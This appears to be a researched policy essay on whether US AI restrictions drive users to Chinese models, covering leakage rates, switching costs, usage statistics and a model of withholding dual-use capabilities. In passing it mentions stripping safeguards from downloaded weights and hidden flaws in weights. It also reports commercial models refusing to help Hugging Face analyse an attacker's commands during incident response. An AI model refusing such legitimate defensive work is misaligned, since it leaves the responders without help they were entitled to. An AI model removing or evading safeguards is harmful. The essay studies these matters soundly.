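# Do unilateral AI restrictions push users toward foreign models? The national security argument and the evidence

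## What is the argument that AI restrictions help foreign models?

A unilateral AI restriction is a limit that one country imposes without matching limits in rival countries. Opponents often argue that if users lose access to a domestic AI model, or if it becomes more expensive or arrives later, they will switch to a foreign one, leaving the country that imposed the restriction less secure. In 2026 the dispute is mainly about the United States and China. The US government has begun to influence when American companies release their strongest models and to whom, while Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download.

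Aaron Ginn, who runs the AI data-centre company HydraHost, argued in the Washington Examiner's *America can’t afford to restrict open-source AI models* (2026) that limits on American open models "would simply ensure the world’s open AI ecosystem is Chinese" rather than get rid of open AI.

### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, and users run the model on their own or rented computers. As the American Action Forum explains in *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, fully open-source models also come with their training code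 and data. Most open-weight developers don't release those.

The developer of a closed model can cut off users who misuse it. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, includes an example that OpenAI gave the US government. OpenAI and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems.

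Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users can run the file without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to close or server to shut off. They can also train the model further on their own data, remove its safeguards and publish the result under a new name. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that the original developers do not control who has the model or what people do to it. A government can order a developer to stop posting a file, but the copies already made will keep working.

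This leaves users of American models more exposed to political decisions than users of Chinese ones. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two of its leading models for every customer worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No official in Washington or Beijing could switch off a Chinese model that a bank has already saved to its own disks. A buyer who worries about losing access therefore has a reason to prefer a downloadable model, whatever country it comes from.

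### The four links

The argument is a chain of four claims:

1. A rule makes domestic models costlier, weaker or unavailable.
2. Users leave those models as a result.
3. They go to foreign models, and not to other domestic ones.
4. The move harms national security.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

Some rules barely burden domestic models. If a law requires developers to publish a safety plan they have already written, users will probably never notice. Google observed in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) that most leading laboratories already have such plans. A licence that holds a model back for months is a heavier burden. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research behind that view concerns environmental regulation, so it is weak evidence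 of how a release licence affects an AI company.

Even when a rule has a real effect on a domestic model, users may keep using the model, perhaps because it still does the job better or because switching would mean rewriting software built around it. The rule's effect is the difference between actual adoption and what adoption would have been without the rule. A start-up that would have switched to a cheaper Chinese model anyway is not evidence of that effect.

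Advocates tend to give little attention to where departing users go. A company that loses one American service can usually buy another. The leakage rate is the gain in use of foreign models divided by the loss in use of the restricted domestic models, both caused by the rule. If a rule causes 100 customers to leave the restricted models, and 80 move to other American models and 20 to Chinese ones, the leakage rate is 20%. The rate should be higher when a rule covers a whole category of product, and Ginn's argument depends on this. He has in mind governments and companies that want systems they can run without anyone's permission while keeping data at home. Only open models suit them, so they would have no American substitute if American open models disappeared. His reasoning applies poorly to a limit on one closed model.

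The last step in the argument is that using foreign models causes harm. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the Chinese developer DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data. Others worry more about influence over technical standards. How harmful a model is depends on how people use it. Someone who runs a downloaded model on an isolated machine sends no data to China, which removes most of the worry about data, but any flaw the developer hid in the weights would still be there.

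### Three strengths of the claim

People who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about how much it proves. In its weakest form, the claim is only that some users will switch to foreign models. That is almost certain for any rule that noticeably burdens users, and a few annoyed customers switching is enough to show it.

A stronger claim is that so many users will move that the country will lose its lead in the market. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned of this in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), writing that American limits on release and export threatened to "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in the development and foreign sale of models. Testing this claim requires comparing market share figures with a baseline.

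The strongest claim is that the shift to foreign models harms security more than the restriction helps it. Market figures are not enough to test this claim, because it also depends on how much harm the restriction prevents. A rule that keeps a model with serious hacking ability away from criminals might justify many lost sales.

Writers easily move from the weak claim to the strong one. In late 2024, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* said limits on American open models would be "disastrous for the country’s national security" and would give market share to adversaries. Its evidence was that Chinese models had climbed the rankings and gained users, especially in poorer countries. This happened while American developers were free to publish their weights, so it shows little about how much a restriction would add to that growth.

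A second objection is often made alongside this one. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the 2024 report, warns that if other capable countries leave open weights unrestricted, the risks "will persist regardless of U.S. policy." That could be true even if no user changed models. It suggests that the rule achieves little, whereas the argument about foreign models is that the rule does damage.

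### Which restrictions are at issue

The word "restriction" covers measures that work in quite different ways, and the argument fits some of them much better than others.

| Restriction | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Release licence | A developer needs government approval before offering a model | Usually domestic developers |
| Pre-release testing | Officials or auditors examine a model before launch | Domestic developers, or everyone who sells in the country |
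| Limit on publishing weights | The government forbids, delays or sets conditions on posting weights | Domestic developers |
| Limit on foreign customers | A supplier needs an export licence to serve foreign persons | Domestic suppliers |
| State law | A US state imposes duties such as safety plans or liability | On paper, every supplier in the state |
| Ban on foreign models | The government bars some or all users from certain foreign models | Users and hosting companies at home |
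| Chip control | A supplier needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a rival country | Chip suppliers |

The categories overlap in practice. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a formally voluntary review. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model falls under the scheme. Within weeks, the government had used the review to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both called the order a de facto licensing regime, though the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics.

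Unlike the other restrictions, chip controls and bans on foreign models target the rival's products. A ban is meant to stop people at home from using the foreign alternative. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and was relying on narrower steps such as procurement bans. Chip controls are meant to slow the development of the rival's models, but they may also have helped create the alternative. According to an argument in Just Security's *Open Source AI*, Western technology controls pushed Chinese companies into open-source development, where they could get round the pressure.

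The strength of the argument that AI restrictions help foreign models depends largely on whether a rule applies to domestic suppliers or to the domestic market. The argument is strongest against supplier rules, which bind only models made in or supplied from the regulating country, so foreign rivals escape them everywhere. A market rule binds every model offered or used in the country, wherever it comes from. Under an American market rule, a Chinese company that wants American customers has the same duties as an American one. The American company is at a disadvantage only abroad, and only if it carries the cost of the rule into its foreign sales.

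A law that applies to every AI company in a market can end up restricting mainly domestic ones if it is hard to enforce against foreign ones. Lehane complained that American state laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies than PRC-based companies," and OpenAI repeated the point in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. This is plausible for open-weight models whose developers have no US office. But a state can also regulate the American companies that host these models or build products on them, which would close part of the enforcement gap.

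### Who has made the argument

In 2024 American policymakers worried more about rivals using American models than about users turning to foreign ones. Many American open models were then more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and NTIA feared that rivals would build on them, saving the cost of training their own and weakening American chip controls. But its report also included parts of the later argument. NTIA warned that restricting weights could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries and strengthen competitors. It also suggested that developing countries with access to American open models might use those of "countries of concern" less. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models and advised against mandatory restrictions. That November, after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama model, the Republican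 congressman Michael McCaul backed a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights. The Just Security essay of late 2024 was a reply to that proposal.

By March 2025, AI companies were using the argument against regulation by American states. Lehane's submission to the White House listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, counted 781 state AI bills proposed that year, and asked for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), sent the same day, asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models and warned that the Biden administration's AI export rules might be "counterproductive."

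These submissions mixed the claim about users with a second claim, that rules slow American developers down and let China catch up. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the second claim the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it needs three assumptions: that a technical lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that racing ahead improves security. He disputes the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. If leads vanish that fast, giving up safety rules for a little extra speed gains very little. But the smaller gap also supports the claim about users, since people give up less by switching to a model that is nearly as good.

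The White House adopted a positive version of this argument in its July 2025 AI Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan said open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to release weights and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

In June 2026 the same administration began to hold back American models, and critics used the argument against its own policy. On 1 July, Kitson (2026) relayed a CNBC report to that effect in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. Over the summer the debate widened to include open-weight models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argued that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China. The American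 Action Forum reports that more than 20 companies signed a letter against "premature restrictions."

The most awkward doubt about this argument is that price, rather than regulation, may draw customers to foreign models. The American Action Forum cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, and it describes AT&T moving work to open models, some of them Chinese, to cut costs and keep control of its data. Customers with those motives would switch with or without American restrictions. China also regulates AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require algorithm filings, security assessments and adherence to "core socialist values," as Abiri notes, although Beijing dropped the blanket licensing proposed in an earlier draft. Many of the people who make the argument also gain from it. OpenAI invoked China to seek relief from copyright limits as well as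 state bills, as Meyer (2025) reported in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, and Ginn's company sells data-centre services to the AI industry. Their self-interest does not make them wrong, and not every company has kept the same position. By June 2026 Google was proposing a federally overseen regulator that would check leading developers' safety practices before they launch a model.

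## How could a domestic rule move users to a foreign model?

A business switches AI models when the gain in quality, price or trust in the supplier is worth the work of switching. A domestic rule moves users to a foreign model only if it changes one of these factors enough to make the switch worthwhile.

The simplest way is through price. If testing and paperwork cost a developer money, it may charge more, and some customers who were already close to leaving will go, though probably not many. Lisk's (2026) student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimated demand using six months of data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models through one interface. A 10% rise in the price of one of a developer's product tiers was associated with a fall in use of about 8%, or 11% under a different assumption about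 the size of the wider market. A compliance cost that added 1% to the bill would therefore lose the developer about 1% of its use, and only part of that would move to foreign models.

A rule can also make a model worse by delaying it or forcing it to refuse certain requests. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes how refusals affected Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, when it investigated a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. The response team first sent the attacker's commands to leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused to analyse them. The team then completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. No law required those refusals, but a law that did would push users toward foreign models in the same way.

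A domestic rule can raise or lower users' trust in a country's models. A bank might prefer a model that official testers have examined. An order that cuts off foreign customers lowers trust, and can do so even for models it doesn't cover. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, France's president cautioned European governments against relying on AI that could vanish from one day to the next, a worry that applies to every closed American model.

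### Where the leavers go

The leakage rate is the share of the restricted models' lost use that foreign models pick up. It is closely related to the diversion ratio, which competition authorities use to judge how directly two merging firms compete. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines the diversion ratio for a tiny rise in one product's price as the purchases a rival gains divided by the purchases the first product loses. If a rule acts like a small price rise, the leakage rate is the sum of the diversion ratios for all the foreign models.

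Climate economists use a similar measure called carbon leakage. When one country taxes carbon and some production moves abroad, leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut at home. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so leakage of 100% means the tax did not reduce total emissions. For AI, leakage of 100% would not necessarily mean that a restriction had failed, because a user who moves to a Chinese model may do no harm, and the restriction may have had a purpose other than keeping customers.

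A hypothetical market of 100 users shows how much the result depends on the rule. Before the rule, 40 use a US model that the government is about to restrict, 30 use other US models, 20 use Chinese models and 10 use no AI model.

| Invented case | Restricted model | Other US | Chinese | None | Chinese gain | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | – | – |
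| (a) Withdrawal, leavers spread in proportion | 0 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 33% |
| (b) Withdrawal, 80% of leavers stay with US models | 0 | 62 | 25.3 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 13% |
| (c) Withdrawal of all US models | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 67% |
| (d) Restricted model loses a fifth of its appeal | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 33% |
| (e) Withdrawal, and other US models also lose a fifth of their appeal | 0 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 43% |

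In case (a), the 40 leavers split in the same proportions as the other 60 users. Half switch to other US models, a third switch to Chinese models, and a sixth stop using AI. In case (b), eight leavers look beyond US models, and they split two to one between switching to Chinese models and not using AI. In case (c), no US models are available to the 70 leavers, so two-thirds of them switch to Chinese models.

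Case (d) uses each option's number of users as a measure of its appeal and lowers the restricted model's appeal from 40 to 32. Total appeal falls to 92, so the Chinese share becomes 20 out of 92, or 21.7%. The leakage rate is the same as in case (a), but Chinese models gain fewer than two users because only about five people leave the restricted model. A leakage rate should therefore be reported with the number of users who left.

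Case (e) adds the French president's worry. The order withdraws one model, and customers also value the other American models a fifth less, so Chinese models gain 17 users instead of 13.3.

The outcome therefore depends on how broad and severe the rule is and how close the substitutes are. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) expects demand to move to providers outside Western rules if governments impose broad, severe restrictions on access and offer no supervised alternative. He also expects "shadow AI", meaning use through informal channels, which would not appear in customer counts.

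### How close the substitutes are

Economists call the proportional spread in case (a) the logit assumption, after the standard model of choice that produces it. The assumption is convenient but often wrong. When a café runs out of one kind of tea, the customers who wanted it tend to switch to another tea, rather than coffee, more often than last week's sales would predict.

Lisk's thesis tested how separate the users of open and closed models are. When the price of one product rose, demand moved about 15 times more strongly towards products in the same group than towards products in the other. This ratio is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 49), but even at the low end, demand is far from spreading proportionally across the two groups. Switching models also takes very little work on OpenRouter, so one would expect the groups to mix more there than elsewhere.

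Those estimates can be applied to the invented market if all its US models are closed and all its Chinese models are open. In case (a), withdrawing the restricted model cuts the combined pull of the US models from 70 to 30. Under Lisk's estimates, most of the users who leave switch to the remaining closed models, and the US models' pull as a group falls only to about 58 (70 × (30/70)^0.22). Chinese models gain 2.7 of the 40 users who leave, a leakage rate of about 7%.

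That figure is low, and it may be too low for late 2026. Lisk's data end in February, before Chinese developers released the year's strongest open models. He also had to guess the size of the market outside OpenRouter.

The same finding suggests the opposite for a limit on American open-weight models, because their users would look first to other open models, many of which are Chinese. Ginn has this case in mind, and Lisk's result supports him on it.

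Model launches offer a second check, since a launch is roughly a withdrawal in reverse. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped, while use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Claude users saw another Claude model as the natural replacement, so an order that leaves a developer's next-best model on sale should push fewer users to foreign models than one that removes the whole family. The other two launches, both of Google models, did not visibly reduce use of any other model and seem to have brought new use to the platform. Three launches over three months are limited evidence, and Fradkin presents the work as descriptive.

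### What slows switching

AI developers regularly retire their old models, which shows what users do when they have to move. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. Where the programmer named the new model, only 8% had moved to a different provider. Between 68% and 74% had stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the successor it recommended, and 16% had added a second provider. Projects whose software had broken were no more likely to switch providers than the rest.

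Kim's study is the best available evidence that users forced off a model don't necessarily move to a rival. But a provider that retires a model has a replacement ready, usually a better one, while a government order may take away the newest model and leave only older ones. Kim's sample also includes only public code that someone fixed, so it leaves out projects whose owners gave up.

The amount of code involved was mostly small. Kim sorted the applications by type:

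| Type of application | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|
| Sends prompts to a model and uses the reply | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 63 |
| Has the model search a store of documents | 155 |
| Relies on a model the user has trained further | 693 |

Nearly four in five applications were of the simplest type. Six lines of code would deter almost no one from switching, so something else must keep most of these users with their current supplier.

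Whether users move depends partly on how much testing a new model requires. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes how a company moved a commercial question-answering system between models. Developers tune their prompts to a particular model, so testing a new one fairly requires rewriting the prompts and then checking quality, speed and cost for existing customers. Developers must repeat this work about once a year because models are retired. The work makes it harder to move to a foreign model, but a company that must re-test anyway can add a Chinese model to the trial with little extra effort.

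Contracts and liability matter more for large institutions. Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that customers buy a service that includes the model, the software that runs it, search tools, computing capacity and promises about security and uptime. Users also build up chat histories, permissions and links to other programs that are hard to move between suppliers. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility for failures. Model weights alone provide neither, and using a Chinese supplier raises the further problem of Chinese laws on cooperation with state intelligence.

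Limited capacity can also slow a move to foreign models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted it. Foreign developers could face the same shortage if American models were suddenly withdrawn.

All these switching costs protect an American model much better against a burdensome rule than against a withdrawal. A customer facing a 5% price rise can stay and avoid the work of moving, but one whose model has been withdrawn must do that work whichever replacement it picks, so only the differences between replacements affect its choice. If it picks a Chinese model, the same costs discourage it from returning when the government lifts the order. A short withdrawal could therefore have lasting effects, though Kim's figures suggest that most customers would pick something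 close to what they had.

Switching costs do not always stop a firm from moving. According to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, and its head, Crivello, said the Chinese model was ten times cheaper. He announced the move in June 2026, the month of the order against Anthropic, but he gave price as the reason. Most firms have not followed. MIT Sloan reports an estimate that the AI industry could save about $25 billion a year, before switching costs, by using open models wherever they do the job as well. Nagle, one of the researchers behind the estimate, says switching costs are a valid reason for companies to hold back, though some of their other reasons rest on misconceptions.

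### What speeds it up

Routing services remove much of the technical work of switching models. On OpenRouter, a developer can change models by changing a name in a request, or set a second model to take over when the first one fails. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that capable new open models won significant use there within weeks, and that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from no traffic to substantial traffic in one quarter. They interpret this as a sign that switching is easy. Several of them work for OpenRouter, which sells a service for switching between models, and the others work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fast growth is also weak evidence of switching. The Google models whose launches Fradkin studied grew quickly without visibly taking demand from rivals, and the same may be true of some Chinese models.

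Few applications are set up this way. Only about 3% of the changes Kim studied were in code that already passed its requests through a routing layer. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that more than half of Azure's business customers used a single model in any given month. Most of those using several put over 90% of their use into one. Firms like these have no second supplier already running that could take over the next day. But the share using several models doubled from about 25% to 50% in the two years to mid-2025, so reliance on a single model is weakening.

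American cloud companies may do more than the routers to make Chinese models easy to adopt. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed models from MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team in *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025), and told customers they could change models without rewriting their applications. Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) listed six more, all Chinese. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and by 30 July Microsoft's cloud customers could use it through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Moonshot then began early-stage talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 in return for up to 30% of the revenue, according to people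 close to the talks cited by Reuters and relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

Hosting of this kind removes several of the obstacles that Taboga describes. The customer keeps its existing contract and billing, and does not have to send its data to China. But Amazon's list of 18 also included open models from Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Easier switching leads more people to leave a restricted model, and they can reach an American replacement as easily as a Chinese one. Easier switching therefore raises the leakage rate only if the Chinese models on the list are better or cheaper, or if the rule has removed the American ones.

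### When substitution defeats withholding

So far the users have been ordinary customers. A government that restricts a model for security reasons cares more about a few dangerous users, and about whether they can get the same abilities elsewhere. Commey's paper on withholding is a mathematical model of that problem. A laboratory has built a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and Commey compares four ways of handling it:

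- keep it behind a controlled service;
- give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights;
- publish the weights with safeguards;
- publish them with almost none.

Three groups want the model. If the laboratory withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Defenders can also look for substitutes, but they often have less money and fewer options. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to search for a substitute and mostly use whatever is easy to get.

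In Commey's model, adversaries and defenders searching for an adequate substitute each find one at a random time, at a constant rate per year. The starting rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each route to a substitute adds to a group's rate, so a new Chinese open-weight model shortens the average wait for both groups.

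His first result is that, when later years are discounted, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. His second result is about what publication adds. A group that finds substitutes at rate *a* has a probability of e^(−at) of still lacking one after *t* years, and publication helps the group only if it still lacks one. With the starting values and a one-year horizon, if both groups find the model equally useful, publication adds 0.39 units of capability for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders, so withholding holds back defenders more.

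That does not make publication the better policy, because it also arms the opportunists and nobody can undo it. Commey works out how fast adversaries must find substitutes for publication to be better than permanent control. The answer depends on θ, which is the net damage publication would do if adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model for ever. The threshold rate is r × θ/(1 − θ), where *r* is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35 a year. If θ is one half, the threshold is 0.35, and publication is better if adversaries need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, they must need less than about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, no speed of substitution would justify publication, and if it is zero or less, publication is justified even if adversaries never find a substitute.

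A head start helps defenders only if they install their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. With Commey's starting values, defenders manage this about 70% of the time in a one-year window. With slower defenders and much faster adversaries, at rates of 0.5 and 4, they manage it 11% of the time, and a longer window hardly helps.

Commey then ran a fuller version of the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the cases in which adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those in which they were fastest. Misuse by opportunists made a bigger difference, as controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases where such misuse was lowest and 38.2%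 where it was highest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions tested. The overall share for controlled access rose to 32.3% with a wider range and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one.

Opponents of American restrictions usually describe the extreme case, in which the adversary already has an adequate substitute. Withholding a model then does nothing to stop that adversary and deprives defenders of a tool. The only remaining reasons to withhold it are to prevent misuse by less capable people and to keep the ability to take it back.

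Two assumptions in Commey's model fit the dispute over Chinese models poorly. He treats opportunists as having almost no access to substitutes, which is doubtful when the substitute is a free download or a cheap hosted service. If opportunists can use the Chinese model too, withholding the American one prevents less misuse than he assumes. Defenders can also use the Chinese model, so they lose less as well. The size of both effects depends on what people can run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, which puts a private copy beyond the reach of a small hospital or a lone criminal.

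The other weak assumption is that a substitute is either adequate or useless, when real substitutes are partly adequate for a limited time. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tasks. He warns against treating that lag as the time an adversary needs, since stealing weights could take less time and building a working attack could take more. The time an adversary needs is an input to his model, and nobody has measured it.

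## How much are Chinese models used, and why?

Chinese models were spreading fast among American companies months before the US government withdrew any American model. Anyone measuring the effect of a restriction has to subtract this earlier growth.

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter and count tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. A model's token share is its percentage of all the tokens a platform processes, so it measures volume rather than spending.

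Quartz (2026), relaying a CNBC report, put Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter at 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and above 30% in every week from 8 February 2026. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, based on OpenRouter's data, put the share at about 58% in mid-July, triple the mid-January level.

| Period | Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter |
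|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% |
| Mid-January 2026 | about 19% |
| Weeks from 8 February to early July 2026 | above 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| First week of July 2026 | 63% |
| Mid-July 2026 | about 58% |

Chinese models first overtook American ones on this measure in March, three months before the order against Anthropic, so the order cannot explain the rise up to then.

The end of the series is harder to interpret because sources differ. CNBC reported a peak of 46% on 7 July, while Wallstreetcn gave 63% for the first week of July. CNBC's data may have ended before the final jump, or the two may have counted companies differently. Bloomberg also found roughly 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). If the figures are comparable, part of the rise came in the weeks around the June order, so that part can't be treated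 as baseline.

Between mid-January and mid-July, Chinese models' share rose by about 39 percentage points, or 1.5 points a week. At that pace, it would rise six points in four weeks even if a rule introduced during that time had no effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the rule look responsible for the increase.

### Growth across the whole platform

Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models' weekly share of use among all OpenRouter users rose from as low as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. It averaged 13% over the year to November 2025.

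Taboga estimated what happened to the closed models of the four leading US laboratories, which he takes to be Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US laboratories' closed models (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories kept almost all of their share in 2025 but lost most of it in the first half of 2026. Their volume still grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period. In the first half of 2026 it almost tripled, while the volume of all other models on the platform grew about sixteenfold. Those other models aren't all Chinese, since they include open models from American companies, some of them from the four laboratories themselves.

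Domestic models' share can fall without users leaving them. Here, domestic use did not fall, and much of the increase in use of Chinese models came from new work.

Much of that new work came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, while agents' share rose from 19% to 79%. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times, so one company running a cheap model this way can use more tokens than a great many people asking an expensive model a few questions each.

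The Chinese share of tokens on OpenRouter seems to have levelled off in the autumn. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models had 61.2 trillion of 127 trillion tokens, or 48%, in the week of 7–13 September. Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, put the share at 50% in early October. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) put it at 53% in the week ending 22 November. These figures cover all users, and more than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States.

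They also appear to count only the models near the top of the weekly ranking. In September the Chinese and American totals together covered only about two-thirds of all tokens. In the October week the Chinese total rose by 51% and the American total by 17%, but the whole platform grew by less than 4%. If the totals covered every Chinese and American model, use of all other models would have had to fall by more than a quarter in seven days. More likely, some models climbed into the ranking and all their tokens entered the count at once. The autumn shares are therefore probably too low for both countries.

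They also depend heavily on a single product, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which processed 41 trillion tokens in that October week, nearly a quarter of the platform's total.

### Tokens and money

Chinese models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models, Chinese and otherwise, handled the other 20% at $0.23 per million, which works out to about 3% of spending.

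The gap must have narrowed since then, but it is probably still wide. If Chinese tokens cost 60% to 90% less than the other tokens US companies were buying in July 2026, then Chinese models, with 58% of the volume, accounted for 12% to 36% of the spending.

The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Paid use grew 44-fold over that period, while spending grew 7.6-fold.

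The right measure of use depends on the concern. American laboratories' income, which pays for their next models, depends on how much users spend. The risk of a hidden flaw depends on what the models are used for, which neither token counts nor spending totals measure. In the 2025 data, role-playing and other creative dialogue made up about a third of the use of Chinese open models, and programming and technology made up about 39%. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues examined.

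### Beyond OpenRouter

Because OpenRouter makes switching between models easy, its customers are more likely than most to switch. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers, which hides some use of Chinese models.

In August, Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In July 2026, 6.1% of the businesses that paid for AI were paying for a model-serving platform, a type of service that offers open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. That is a much slower rise than the one on OpenRouter. However, the Ramp figure counts companies rather than tokens, and a few heavy users can generate most of the tokens. It probably also misses companies that use Chinese models through a general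 cloud account with Amazon or Microsoft.

Chatbot users have mostly stayed with American products. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a RAND study, used website traffic data from 135 countries to track visits to the main American and Chinese chatbots from April 2024 to May 2025. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, visits to Chinese chatbots rose by 460% in two months, and their share of all visits rose from 3% to 13%. Visits to American chatbots kept growing, and DeepSeek did not draw visitors away from other Chinese services.

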